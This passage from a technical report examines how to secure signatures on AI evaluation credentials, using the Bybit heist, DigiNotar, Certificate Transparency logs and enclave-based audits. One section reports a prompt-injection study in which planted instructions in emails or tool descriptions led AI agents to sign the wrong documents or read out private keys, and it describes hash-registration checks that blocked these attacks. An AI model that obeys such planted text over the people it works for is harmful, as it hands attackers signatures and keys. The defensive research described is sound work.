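| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |
| Attached data | None | A command with the name of an ordinary token transfer |

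In an ordinary call, the contract being called runs its own code on its own data. In a delegatecall, the calling contract runs the other contract's code on the calling contract's data. The data in Bybit's wallet included the address of the program that the wallet ran, which contained its signature rules. The attackers' "transfer" command overwrote that address with the address of a program they controlled, instead of moving tokens, and from then on they needed no signature from Bybit.

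The attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or about two and a half minutes. Two minutes after the malicious transaction, they restored the clean file on Safe's site. But browsers keep copies of the files they load, so the security firm Sygnia still found the altered code on every machine that Bybit had used to start or sign the transfer. In its interim report, Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). A second firm, Verichains, investigated independently and came to the same conclusions, according to DL News.

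The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated a week later that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's contracts or source code. That can be true, because the attackers changed the file that the website delivered and left the source code alone, so a source code audit would have missed the change. An evaluation body whose approvers review credentials on a web page is exposed to the same kind of attack, since the page can change between one approval and the next. Installing a fixed version of the approval program on each approver's computer and checking its hash would be safer.

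### Three signatures based on one web page

All three signatures were genuine, and the wallet checked them correctly. The thieves controlled no signer but decided what every signer saw.

Extra signers help catch wrong content when they have separate ways to inspect it. If three signers each inspect the content separately and have a 30% chance of noticing that it is wrong, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they all read only the same web page, and the page shows a perfect copy of the intended transfer, the chance is zero however many signers there are.

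The signers had a second source of information, the screens of their Ledger devices, and accounts differ over how much blame they deserve for not making better use of it. Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they signed blindly, without verifying the full details on the device. Candide's *What Blind Signing Actually Means* blames the procedure, arguing that for anything more complicated than a simple payment, such a device shows two hashes, from which a person can't tell what the transaction will do.

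Rivas and colleagues take a position between the two. They had to infer what the signers saw, but some hardware wallets can display the separate fields of a message like this one, and checking the operation type and the data closely could have prevented the theft. But Bybit had properly approved another delegatecall on 14 January, so a "1" in the operation type field need not have alarmed anyone. The procedure looks like the better explanation. Three senior people with every reason to be careful made the same mistake on the same day, which suggests that the task was too hard.

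According to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), a careful signer would have to check the data for each transaction on the main computer, compare the data's hash with the one on the hardware wallet, and then repeat the comparison on a separate computer. The security firm calls this an "impossible security burden". Signers can also easily make the mistake of copying the data from the suspect web page into a second program, which only confirms that the attackers' data match the attackers' hash.

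The first signature to reach Safe's server came with the original transfer but didn't match it. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the server accepted the pair anyway, and they confirmed that it now rejects such a mismatch. That automatic check would have stopped this version of the attack at the first signature. It would not have stopped every version, because the attackers controlled the page and could have shown later signers a false description of whatever the server had stored. An evaluator's signing service should still verify each approval against the stored credential as soon as the approval arrives.

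### What Bybit and the industry changed

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. Bybit announced in *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) that it had finished nine security audits within a month and adopted more than 50 measures. The measures include hardware security modules, multi-party computation (the family of methods that includes threshold signatures) and a new procedure in which security experts supervise each authorisation from start to finish.

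Hardware security modules and multi-party computation protect keys, but nobody stole a key from Bybit. A threshold scheme would have produced a single valid signature on the same wrong content. Expert supervision comes closer to addressing the problem, provided the experts look at something other than the signers' screens.

Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that can make only the few kinds of transfer Bybit needs, so that a device can display each one in plain words. They also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed rules. A rule that the cold wallet may send ether only to listed addresses would have caught this transaction. But the wallet accepted a fully signed transaction from anyone, and the attackers submitted this one themselves, so they could have bypassed a purely advisory service. The rules would be effective only if the service held one of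 the required keys or the wallet enforced them.

On 12 May 2026 a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched an open standard for making transactions readable, which Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, presents as a way to end blind signing. A contract's developer writes a file that translates each of its commands into plain language. Independent reviewers attest that the translation is accurate, and each wallet maker decides which reviewers to trust, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*. Ledger explains that the text then appears on the signing device's screen, where an altered web page can't change it. A separate proposal, *ERC-8213*, would have wallets always offer to show a hash of what the user is about to sign, so that the user can compare it with one computed elsewhere.

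The attackers' contract would presumably have had no reviewed translation, so the standard would have helped Bybit only if the device had refused the transaction or given a warning that busy people would take seriously. Evaluation credentials are a much easier case because they can all have the same dozen fields, which one reviewed template would cover, whereas Ethereum wallets must handle any contract that anyone writes.

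### Hardware alone and AI agents

Software developers increasingly let AI agents sign code and documents for them. An agent reads emails, files and web pages, any of which may contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent can also request signatures, an outsider may obtain one by planting instructions in an email. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, August 2026), a paper from Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, tests how far a hardware keystore, such as an HSM or a smart card, protects against this.

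Sambrook and Sovio gave each agent one of three signing tasks, such as reading a contract and then signing it. The material also contained one of four planted instructions. Two were to sign a different document, one was to sign an extra document first, and one was to read out the private key. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times with each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for 144 trials without their protective checks and another 144 with them.

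| Planted instruction | Where the key was in the unprotected trials | Successes without the checks | Successes with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | Keystore | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 |
| Sign an extra document first | Keystore | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | Ordinary file | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 |
| All | | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

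The headline figure, a fall from 18.1% to zero, combines two different baselines. Only the signing attacks in the first two rows ran against a keystore with the checks switched off, so only they show the result for hardware alone. Attackers got a signature in 18 of those 108 trials (16.7%). The keystore prevented theft of the key, because the agent had no key file to read, but it still signed the wrong document in those 18 trials because the requests were valid and came from an agent with permission to make them.

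The 18.1% figure is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in practice. Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow all instructions, to test the checks rather than the models' caution. They left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, because it followed the planted text in only 1 of 48 trials. Results varied even for the same model, with gpt-oss-120b following the planted text in 14.6% of attacks in the main experiment and 21.7% in an earlier run through a different provider.

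The finding of zero successes is more reliable because it follows mainly from a fixed comparison of two hashes, which gives the same result however the model behaves. On statistics alone, 144 trials without a success would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Most of the trials used a software imitation of an HSM, but that hardly matters for this question because a real device accepts the same commands, and the same code passed its tests on a physical security chip.

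### Registering the hash before the agent starts

The comparison works like this:

1. A person, or a program that the person trusts, decides which document to sign and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. That person or program registers the hash with the software that guards the keystore, using a command that the agent can't see or call.
3. The agent starts work. It reads whatever the task requires and eventually asks for a signature.
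4. The guard software hashes the document that the agent has submitted. If the two hashes match, the request can go on to the keystore. If they differ, the software refuses within a millisecond.

The order makes this secure because planted text can influence only what happens after the agent has read it, and by then the choice of document is fixed. The guard software holds one hash at a time, and each new hash replaces the last, so an attacker can't reuse an approval from an earlier document. The checks also didn't interfere with honest work, as the agents completed all 20 of the harmless tasks they attempted.

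Sometimes nobody can name the document in advance, as when a user tells an agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. The system then holds the request and asks a human, and it refuses if no answer comes in time. Sambrook and Sovio tested this in a related experiment that hid the attack in the descriptions of the agent's tools. Two of the models signed the wrong document in 87% and 100% of trials without protection, and in none with the human step.

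However, no human looked at those requests, and they timed out. The experiment shows that a doubtful request stops and waits, but not that the person who reads it will decide correctly. Bybit's three executives were in that person's position. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that a stream of requests could wear people down until they approve everything, and their prototype doesn't limit the number of requests. The system also uses a language model to check whether a request fits the user's original instructions, but this filter proved unreliable, and none of the guarantees depend on it.

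An evaluator that copies the design should give the agent a signing key that nothing else uses. If ordinary code-signing tools on the same computer can also reach the keystore, an agent that can run commands could use those tools to bypass the checks. The physical security chip can also be too slow. When 20 agents sent requests at once, 67 of 100 requests failed, nearly all because the agent's permission expired while it waited for the chip.

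### Signing devices that refuse some messages

Sambrook and Sovio's checks run on the computer next to the keystore, and their design assumes that nobody has taken over that computer's operating system. An intruder who had taken it over could skip the checks and send requests straight to the keystore. Moving the checks into the keystore would prevent this.

The TKey, a small USB device from the Swedish company Tillitis, can run short programs of the owner's choice. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a prototype program that signs a message only after checking, on the device, proof that the message is already in a public log. The owner submits the message to the log, then passes the message and the returned proof to the TKey. An intruder on the connected computer could perhaps still get a false message signed, but only after publishing it where others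 can find it. An ECDSA signature takes about 15 seconds this way, which is too slow for a login system but allows up to 5,760 signatures a day, enough for many evaluators.

An intruder can't get around the rule by loading a more permissive program, because the TKey doesn't store the signing key. Each time a program starts, the device hashes a built-in secret together with the program's code. The program then derives the signing key from that hash and its own settings, which include the list of people who may submit messages. Changing the code or the settings produces a different key, and relying parties don't recognise its signatures.

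The same property makes maintenance harder. Fixing even a harmless bug changes the code and therefore the key, so the issuer would have to publish a new public key after every update. The issuer should keep the program short and test it thoroughly before first use.

Möller has also written a program for log operators. It stores the last log state it signed and accepts a new state only with proof that this state extends the old one. This takes about 0.7 seconds. The program needs permanent storage on the device, which in October 2025 only prototypes of the next TKey model had. It would not protect against an attacker who could physically copy and restore that storage.

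An evaluator could write similar rules for credentials. The device could reject a credential with a missing field, one without signatures from two approvers, or one whose dataset hash is the hash of an empty file, like the placeholder in the AgentDID example. It couldn't verify that a score of 0.785 is right, so someone would have to check the score against the evidence.

### What an approver of an evaluation credential needs to see

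The issuer can't register the hash of an evaluation credential before the evaluation, because the score doesn't exist yet. Instead, it can use two registrations. Before the test, it registers the hash of a plan that names the exact model, the test version, the data, the grading program and the settings. Afterwards, a machine outside the operator's control computes the score from the saved outputs, writes the credential and registers its hash with the signing service. If an AI agent handles any of the paperwork, it should start only after this second registration.

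The machine that writes the credential should run an ordinary program rather than a language model. The saved outputs come from the system under test and may contain text that would, intentionally or not, change what a language model writes.

The approver's own device should then show these items in plain words:

| On the approver's screen | Where the approver's device gets it | What a mismatch may reveal |
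|---|---|---|
| Model name and hash | It hashes the model files, or reads the hash from a statement signed by the developer | The result belongs to another version of the model |
| Test version and dataset hash | It hashes the copy of the test in the oversight body's archive | The operator ran an older, easier or incomplete test |
| Score | It runs the grading program on the saved outputs | Someone edited or miscalculated the result |
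| Credential number and dates | It reads them from the credential it is about to approve | The credential is a duplicate, or has a false date |

In each row the device compares its own value with the one in the credential. It must not take its value from the operator's website, or the check becomes circular, like the one Candide describes. The oversight body should buy and manage the device, and a different team from the operator's should write the device's software. The approver should also sign on this device, so nothing can swap the content between the screen and the signature, as happened at Bybit.

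The device should compare complete hashes and show the approver the registered name of the model with a clear "match" or "no match". People who compare 64 hexadecimal digits by eye tend to look at only the first few and the last few. Eight digits have about 4.3 billion possible values, and a forger with a modern graphics card can try that many slightly different credentials within seconds to find one that matches those eight digits.

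Two of these checks are hard to carry out in full. If the developer offers a model only over the internet, the evaluator may never hold the files and has to rely on the hash the developer reports. The approval screen should show this, because the approver is then vouching for less. If a language model did the grading, a second run may give a slightly different score, so the device can recompute the total from the saved verdicts while a person reviews a sample of them.

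None of this would catch an operator who rigged the test run and saved false outputs, since every later comparison would agree with them.

The number of approvals also matters. At two minutes each, 400 credentials a day would take one person more than 13 hours, and the approver would soon be approving them without checking. For routine results, the independent machine can do the comparison and register the hash without a person. People would then handle only mismatches and the few credentials with serious consequences, such as those for a safety evaluation before a model's release. The evaluator could also hold those few for a day before publishing them. Bybit had no such delay, and its ether was gone before anyone there knew something was wrong.

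## DigiNotar, Certificate Transparency and logs that show tampering

When a browser connects to a website, the site sends it a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities their software trusts. A trusted authority can technically sign a certificate for any site. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, used the company's keys to sign at least 531 false certificates for names such as google.com, skype.com and www.cia.gov.

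DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs, but that did not prevent any of this. The security company Fox-IT investigated, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. Its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), could not give a final count of the false certificates because DigiNotar had no reliable record of what its HSMs had signed.

### Keys left active

DigiNotar's HSMs stood in a physically secured room and served several computers over a network. A key worked only while a smart card with a PIN was in the device. Eight servers ran the software that issued certificates, in a part of the network that had no direct connection to the internet. The intruder reached them as follows:

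1. On 17 June the intruder broke into public web servers that ran an outdated program with known flaws.
2. A settings file on one of them contained the password for a database in the office network, and the firewall let the web server connect to it.
3. By 1 July the intruder had reached the certificate servers and held administrator rights that covered all of them. Custom tunnels carried the servers' screens out through a port meant for ordinary encrypted web traffic.
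4. After a week of experiments, the intruder issued 283 certificates on 10 July. Two batches of 124 followed on 18 and 20 July.

The intruder still needed active keys. An authority regularly signs a list of the certificates it has withdrawn, and DigiNotar's software did this automatically, so the company had to leave the keys active. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found automatically signed lists on six of the eight servers. They could rule out forgery only for the set of keys used for shop-payment certificates, because DigiNotar reported that the smart card for those keys had stayed in a vault throughout. The company had no record of when anyone had inserted the other cards.

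ICANN's card holders stay in the room while their HSM is active. DigiNotar could not have done this because its HSMs were always active. An evaluation body that publishes a revocation list every day can avoid this problem by signing the list with a separate key, so that the credential key can stay inactive between signing sessions.

### Why DigiNotar could not list what it had signed

The certificate software wrote its logs to the same servers that the intruder controlled. On one server, logging stopped for eight hours during the intruder's second night. On another, it stopped for six and a half hours after the first large batch. The intruder also deleted records from the certificate databases. The HSMs kept their own logs only briefly and erased them whenever they were switched off. The manufacturer recommended copying these logs to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

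The surviving log entries gave the name in each certificate but not its serial number, which an authority needs to revoke it. Of the 531 false certificates in the logs, the investigators recovered 333. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some of these probably belonged to the missing 198, and others may have come from software errors or from forgeries that left no log entry.

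The software signed blocks of its log files so that tampering could be detected. When a DigiNotar employee ran the check, only two files failed. Staff had abruptly shut down the server while it was writing one of them, which may explain that failure. The other files passed, but that did not rule out tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that the intruder could have copied the databases and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the old copies, whose signatures would still have been valid.

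DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July through a routine test that compared issued certificates with the office records. The test had stopped working, and it raised the alarm once staff repaired it. The company revoked the false certificates it could find and by the end of July believed the problem was over. It had missed a certificate for google.com whose record the intruder had deleted.

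In August someone used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and users in Iran. Many browsers check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise, as the standard then prescribed. It returned "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate, to about 298,000 internet addresses. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome displayed it because Google had built an extra check for its own certificates into the browser, and a false certificate for almost any other company would have caused no warning.

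DigiNotar could not find the certificate in its own software, so staff revoked it by making a new certificate with the same serial number and revoking that one. From 1 September the company's server returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the office records. This check would miss a forged certificate that had the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. Because the intruder might have made such forgeries, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those issued before the intrusion. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

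### From a hash chain to a tree

The DigiNotar break-in helped prompt Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). A team led by Google introduced the system in 2013 (McPherrin, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, 2025). Certificate authorities submit every certificate to logs that other organisations run, and anyone can download the entries. The logs are structured so that outsiders can check them without trusting the operator's files.

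The simplest such structure is a hash chain, which CalyxOS's signing device uses for its log. Anyone who recorded the latest hash can detect a change to an earlier entry. But to confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a relying party would have to recompute every hash from there to the end.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much cheaper. For eight entries, the log operator computes 15 hashes:

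| Level | Hashes | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | H1, H2, ... H8 | One entry each |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | Two neighbouring entry hashes |
| Fours | H1234, H5678 | Two neighbouring pair hashes |
| Root | R8 | H1234 and H5678 |

The root depends on every entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the relying party an **inclusion proof** of three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The relying party already has the entry and the root, and does the following:

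1. It hashes the entry to get H3.
2. It hashes H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. It hashes H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with R8.

If someone had changed even one character of the entry, H3 would be different and the last comparison would fail. To get the same root from a false entry, a forger would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 entries, twenty for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and thirty for a billion. With SHA-256, twenty hashes take up 640 bytes, which is less than many evaluation credentials.

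*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, includes a small precaution that an evaluator writing its own software could easily forget. The operator puts the byte 0x00 in front of an entry before hashing it, and 0x01 in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these markers, a forger could join H3 and H4 and present the result as an entry. Its hash would be H34, so it would have a valid proof although nobody had logged it.

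### Signed states and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof is only as trustworthy as the root hash it is checked against, so the operator regularly publishes a signed log state containing the log's name, the number of entries and the current root hash. The specification *tlog cosignature* gives an example for a log with 20,852,163 entries. The state is three short lines before the signatures, and an inclusion proof for any entry needs at most 25 hashes.

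A signed state fixes the contents of the log at one moment. To show that a later state only adds to an earlier one, the operator provides a **consistency proof**. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. With six entries, the tree consists of a group of four and a pair, so the old root R6 is the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator sends H1234, H56 and H78, and the monitor makes two calculations:

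- It hashes H1234 with H56, and the result must equal the saved R6.
- It hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, then hashes H1234 with that. The result must equal the new R8.

If the operator had replaced entry 3 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed. No single value of H1234 would then lead to both the old root and the new one, so the monitor would detect the change without reading any old entries. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a tree of n entries needs at most log₂(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 21 hashes.

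A backup restored by the intruder at DigiNotar would have failed this test. An outsider who had saved the log's state at 40,000 certificates would have asked for a consistency proof, and the operator could not have produced one from a log rolled back to 39,800.

### What browsers check

A public log is of little use if an authority can leave its false certificates out. Browsers therefore reject certificates that come without evidence of logging. The process usually goes like this:

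1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log operator's server returns a signed timestamp, a promise to include the certificate.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks the timestamps whenever it connects to the site.

Chrome requires two timestamps for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, and the timestamps must come from at least two different organisations. Mozilla's Firefox requires similar numbers. Unlogged certificates did not work in Chrome, but Chrome's makers did not originally treat them as misconduct by the issuing authority. According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Chrome's rules later required authorities to log all website certificates by 15 June 2026, including those not meant for browsers.

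A timestamp is weaker evidence than an inclusion proof, because a faulty or dishonest log operator could issue one and never add the entry. Anyone with the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and the operator's failure to supply one is evidence against it, but ordinary browser users don't do this. In newer kinds of transparency log, the client software checks the inclusion proof itself, according to Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who designed much of the current generation of logs. An evaluator should follow the newer practice. Browsers accept timestamps largely because site owners want certificates immediately, but an evaluation that took a week can wait a few more seconds for a proof.

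Chrome also stops requiring timestamps if it hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days. This keeps old copies of the browser working when new logs replace old ones, but it also lets an attacker who can block updates for that long turn the check off. Software that checks evaluation credentials should instead refuse to accept them until the user updates. At worst, this would delay a purchase, while a browser that did the same would cut its user off from most of the web.

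### Two histories from one log

A log operator can still cheat by keeping two trees. Suppose a log of evaluation credentials has seven honest entries. The operator adds a forged safety credential as the eighth entry in the version it gives a buyer, adds a harmless benchmark result instead in the version it gives a monitor, and signs both states. The buyer's inclusion proof is valid, both versions pass a consistency check against the seven-entry state, and the monitor never sees the forgery.

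Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view defeats their auditing methods, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. But the operator can never merge the two trees again, because every later state consistent with the buyer's version must contain the forgery. The operator therefore has to permanently prevent the buyer and the monitor from comparing the signed states they receive. If they ever find two with the same number of entries but different roots, they have proof of the fraud that anyone can verify.

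A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, reviews several ways to compare log states. Users could exchange the states with each other, which researchers call gossip, or operators could publish them on a blockchain. Browser users who gossip may reveal which sites they visited when they pass on evidence about a certificate.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains how witnesses do this comparison systematically. A witness stores the last state it signed for each log. When the operator submits a new state, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. In the example, a witness that had signed the buyer's version with eight entries would refuse to sign the monitor's version. Relying parties and monitors then accept only states with a required number of witness signatures.

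That number needs more thought than it might seem to, because the operator can show different versions to different witnesses. Two conflicting versions that each need m signatures need 2m altogether. An honest witness signs only one version, so with n witnesses at least 2m − n of them have to be dishonest and sign both. If each witness is also out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, five witnesses give these results:

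| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for two histories | Chance that enough witnesses are available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | Over 99.999% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 99.999% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 95.1% |

Requiring signatures from two of five witnesses gives no protection, since the operator can show one version of the log to two witnesses and another to two others. The 3-of-5 rule that suits a small team of key holders is also rather weak here, because one dishonest witness that signs both versions is enough to defeat it. Four of five is a better choice. A stricter rule is much easier for witnesses to meet than for key holders, because witnesses are programs that can run all day, while key holders are people who travel and fall ill.

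The calculation assumes that buyers and monitors choose from the same five witnesses. If a buyer and a monitor trust groups with no witness in common, the operator can give each group a different history, and every witness will honestly sign what it receives. An issuer should therefore publish one list of witnesses for everybody. A witness must also never be restored from an old backup, because it would lose the record of its latest signature and could then sign a conflicting state.

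Witnesses check that the operator has only added to the log. They don't read the entries, so they would sign the state of a log full of forged credentials. Monitors are responsible for finding the forgeries.

### Storage that blocks deletion

Cloud providers sell storage in which nobody, including the customer's own administrators, can delete or overwrite a file for a set period. It is cheaper and easier to set up than a public log, and auditors know it well. At DigiNotar, it would have stopped the intruder from deleting or changing log entries that the server had already sent, but it would have held no entries for the hours when logging had stopped. Outsiders also cannot check the storage themselves and must rely on the operator or the provider to tell them what it holds.

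| Type of record | Operator changes an old entry | Operator shows different histories | Operator leaves out a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on the signing server | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
| Storage that blocks deletion | The provider prevents it | Outsiders can't tell unless they can read the storage directly | Nobody can tell |
| Hash chain kept by the operator | Only someone who saved an earlier hash can tell | Only people who compare hashes can tell | Nobody can tell |
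| Public Merkle tree log | Anyone with an earlier signed state can tell | Only people who compare states can tell | Relying parties reject the credential |
| The same log with witnesses | Witnesses refuse to sign | Witnesses refuse to sign, if the quorum is large enough | Relying parties reject the credential |

A hash chain is as sensitive to changes as a Merkle tree, but in practice the operator usually holds all the hashes and can recompute them, as at CalyxOS. Sending the latest hash to a few outsiders every day would remove most of that weakness, although each full check would still require the whole chain.

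The last column depends more on the relying parties than on the log, because only their software can refuse a credential that lacks an inclusion proof.

Deletion-proof storage is still useful with a public log. A Merkle tree can be used to detect that an entry is missing but not to restore it, and an evaluator that logs only hashes still needs a safe place to store the credentials.

### Twelve certificates for one address

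Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to public logs, where anyone could have found them. Nobody reported them until September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

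Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong address. Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour, but the other seven stayed valid for anywhere from nine days to more than three months. Three were still valid on 3 September, when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It operates logs itself and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their sites. It names three reasons for its failure:

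- Its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, only about those for names.
- It had so many names and certificates that staff could not keep up with reviewing the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters.
- Because the alerts were so numerous, it had not switched them on for all its own domains.

Cloudflare also missed warnings from outside. Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Two people reported them through Cloudflare's programme for security researchers, on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports. The company did react to the mailing list message within 34 minutes. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

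Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private keys, which Fina says it destroyed, and a way to intercept traffic. The victim's software would also have had to trust Fina. Microsoft's software did by default, but Chrome and Firefox did not, and Fina was not on Apple's or Android's standard lists of trusted authorities.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most DNS programs accept unlogged certificates. Fina could have skipped the logs, and the certificates would still have worked in those programs. In its explanation, Fina seems to treat publishing them as part of the error. Chrome's 2026 rule would probably not have helped, since it applies only to authorities that Chrome trusts. A logging requirement has to come from the software that relies on the certificate.

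An evaluation body is most likely to repeat the second failure in Cloudflare's list. If a monitor sends an email about every new credential, people will soon stop reading the emails. An evaluator's monitor can instead compare each log entry with the schedule of evaluations and raise an alarm only if there is no match. The oversight body should run the monitor, since an operator who forges a credential can also edit the schedule on its own systems. Once a month, the oversight body could add a harmless test credential for a nonexistent model to the log, without telling the people who handle alarms, and measure how long they take to react. Such a drill would reveal the kind of fault DigiNotar had, where its comparison test had stopped working when the company needed it.

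Model developers also have strong reasons to monitor the log, because a forged bad result could harm them and they could lose a sale to a competitor with a forged good one. They can search the log for a model only if its name is readable. A log that contains only hashes protects confidential results but limits this monitoring. A reasonable compromise is to publish the model's name, the credential number and the date, and to hash the rest. The evaluator should add a long random number to the rest before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who knows the test could hash every possible score, from 0.000 to 1.000, and see which one matches the entry.

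### Log designs and witness networks at the end of 2026

Certificate logs originally needed a database server to answer each request individually. The newer design, the Static CT API, stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, which monitors download and other servers can easily copy. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates, tested it for a year with Valsorda's program Sunlight. McPherrin reports that a single server handled all the writes for each log. Sunlight also adds every certificate to the tree before it returns a timestamp, which removes the delay between promising to include a certificate and including it. Valsorda estimated that a log he runs himself costs about $10,000 a year in total.

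The change has been quick. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt would stop writing to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and close them three months later. According to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, Let's Encrypt now runs only the new type. Chrome at first required every certificate to also have a timestamp from an old-style log, to guard against faults in the new software. DeBlasio (2025), writing for Chrome's team in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, and the current policy no longer includes it.

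The old condition ensured some variety in software, and the new logs have less. In March 2026, *Static CT Logs* (Vasily, 2026) reported that most of them used one of two programs, Sunlight or TesseraCT. Cloudflare has written a third, but Chrome's team had rejected its logs for the time being because they were sometimes unavailable. A serious fault in Sunlight could therefore affect several operators at once, even though the browser rules count them as independent.

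Logs also close, and a credential may outlive the log that contains it. Valsorda has copied old certificate logs to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Boneff (2026) later announced in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* that Google would turn off its own copies. A closure matters less to an evaluator if each credential carries its own inclusion proof and a signed log state, because relying parties can check both without contacting the log. Monitors would still need an archive to investigate an old forgery.

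Witness networks are at an earlier stage. The first large one, OmniWitness, followed the log of the signing service Sigstore and logs for Go software, Linux firmware and Android. Its volunteers had trouble keeping their software and their lists of logs up to date. Its successor, the ArmoredWitness, is a small open-source device that a custodian plugs in and that updates itself from a public log of its firmware. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 of these devices. One team, TrustFabric, operates all 15, so anyone who sets a quorum should count them as one witness. Transparency.dev says the network's reputation rests on that team and wants more independent operators to join.

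In February 2026 Google announced Merkle Tree Certificates, a design that merges the certificate with the log. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that an authority signs only the root of a tree that may hold millions of certificates, and each website presents an inclusion proof instead of a separate signature. Google writes that it becomes impossible to issue a certificate without adding it to a public tree. A dishonest authority could presumably still build a tree and show it only to its victim, so the design also depends on independent parties that copy each tree and countersign it. Google is testing the certificates with Cloudflare, using an ordinary certificate as a fallback for each one. It plans to invite experienced log operators to issue them in the first quarter of 2027 and to admit other authorities in the third quarter.

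The same idea could help an evaluator that wants several people to approve its signatures but issues too many credentials to ask them each time. It could collect a day's 5,000 credentials in one tree and have a quorum sign the root once. Each credential would then carry that signature and a proof of at most 13 hashes, and would become valid that evening rather than when the test ended. The signers couldn't read the 5,000 results from the root hash, so before signing, each signer's own device would have to rebuild the tree from the credentials and check every credential against the saved evidence. Otherwise, the evaluator would repeat Bybit's mistake on a larger scale.

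## Attestable Audits and Sigstore, or signing without a long-lived key

Hardware modules, quorums and public logs help an issuer guard a signing key that it will use for months or years. An issuer can instead make a key for a single job and destroy it afterwards, so that nobody can steal it later. But anyone can make a key, so relying parties need another reason to accept a signature from one they have never seen. Attestable Audits, a research design, gives them a chip maker's signature over the program that ran the test. Sigstore, a widely used software signing service, gives them a certificate that names the account that logged in.

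### Running a test inside an enclave

An enclave is an isolated part of a processor. The hardware encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software in it. On request, a security chip signs that hash together with a short piece of data from the software, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of a published program. This is called remote attestation.

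Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply it to a common standoff in AI evaluation. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the auditor won't hand over the test questions, because the developer could train on them. The protocol lets each side send its secrets to the enclave instead:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new key pair. It produces an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
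2. The developer and the auditor check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and data.
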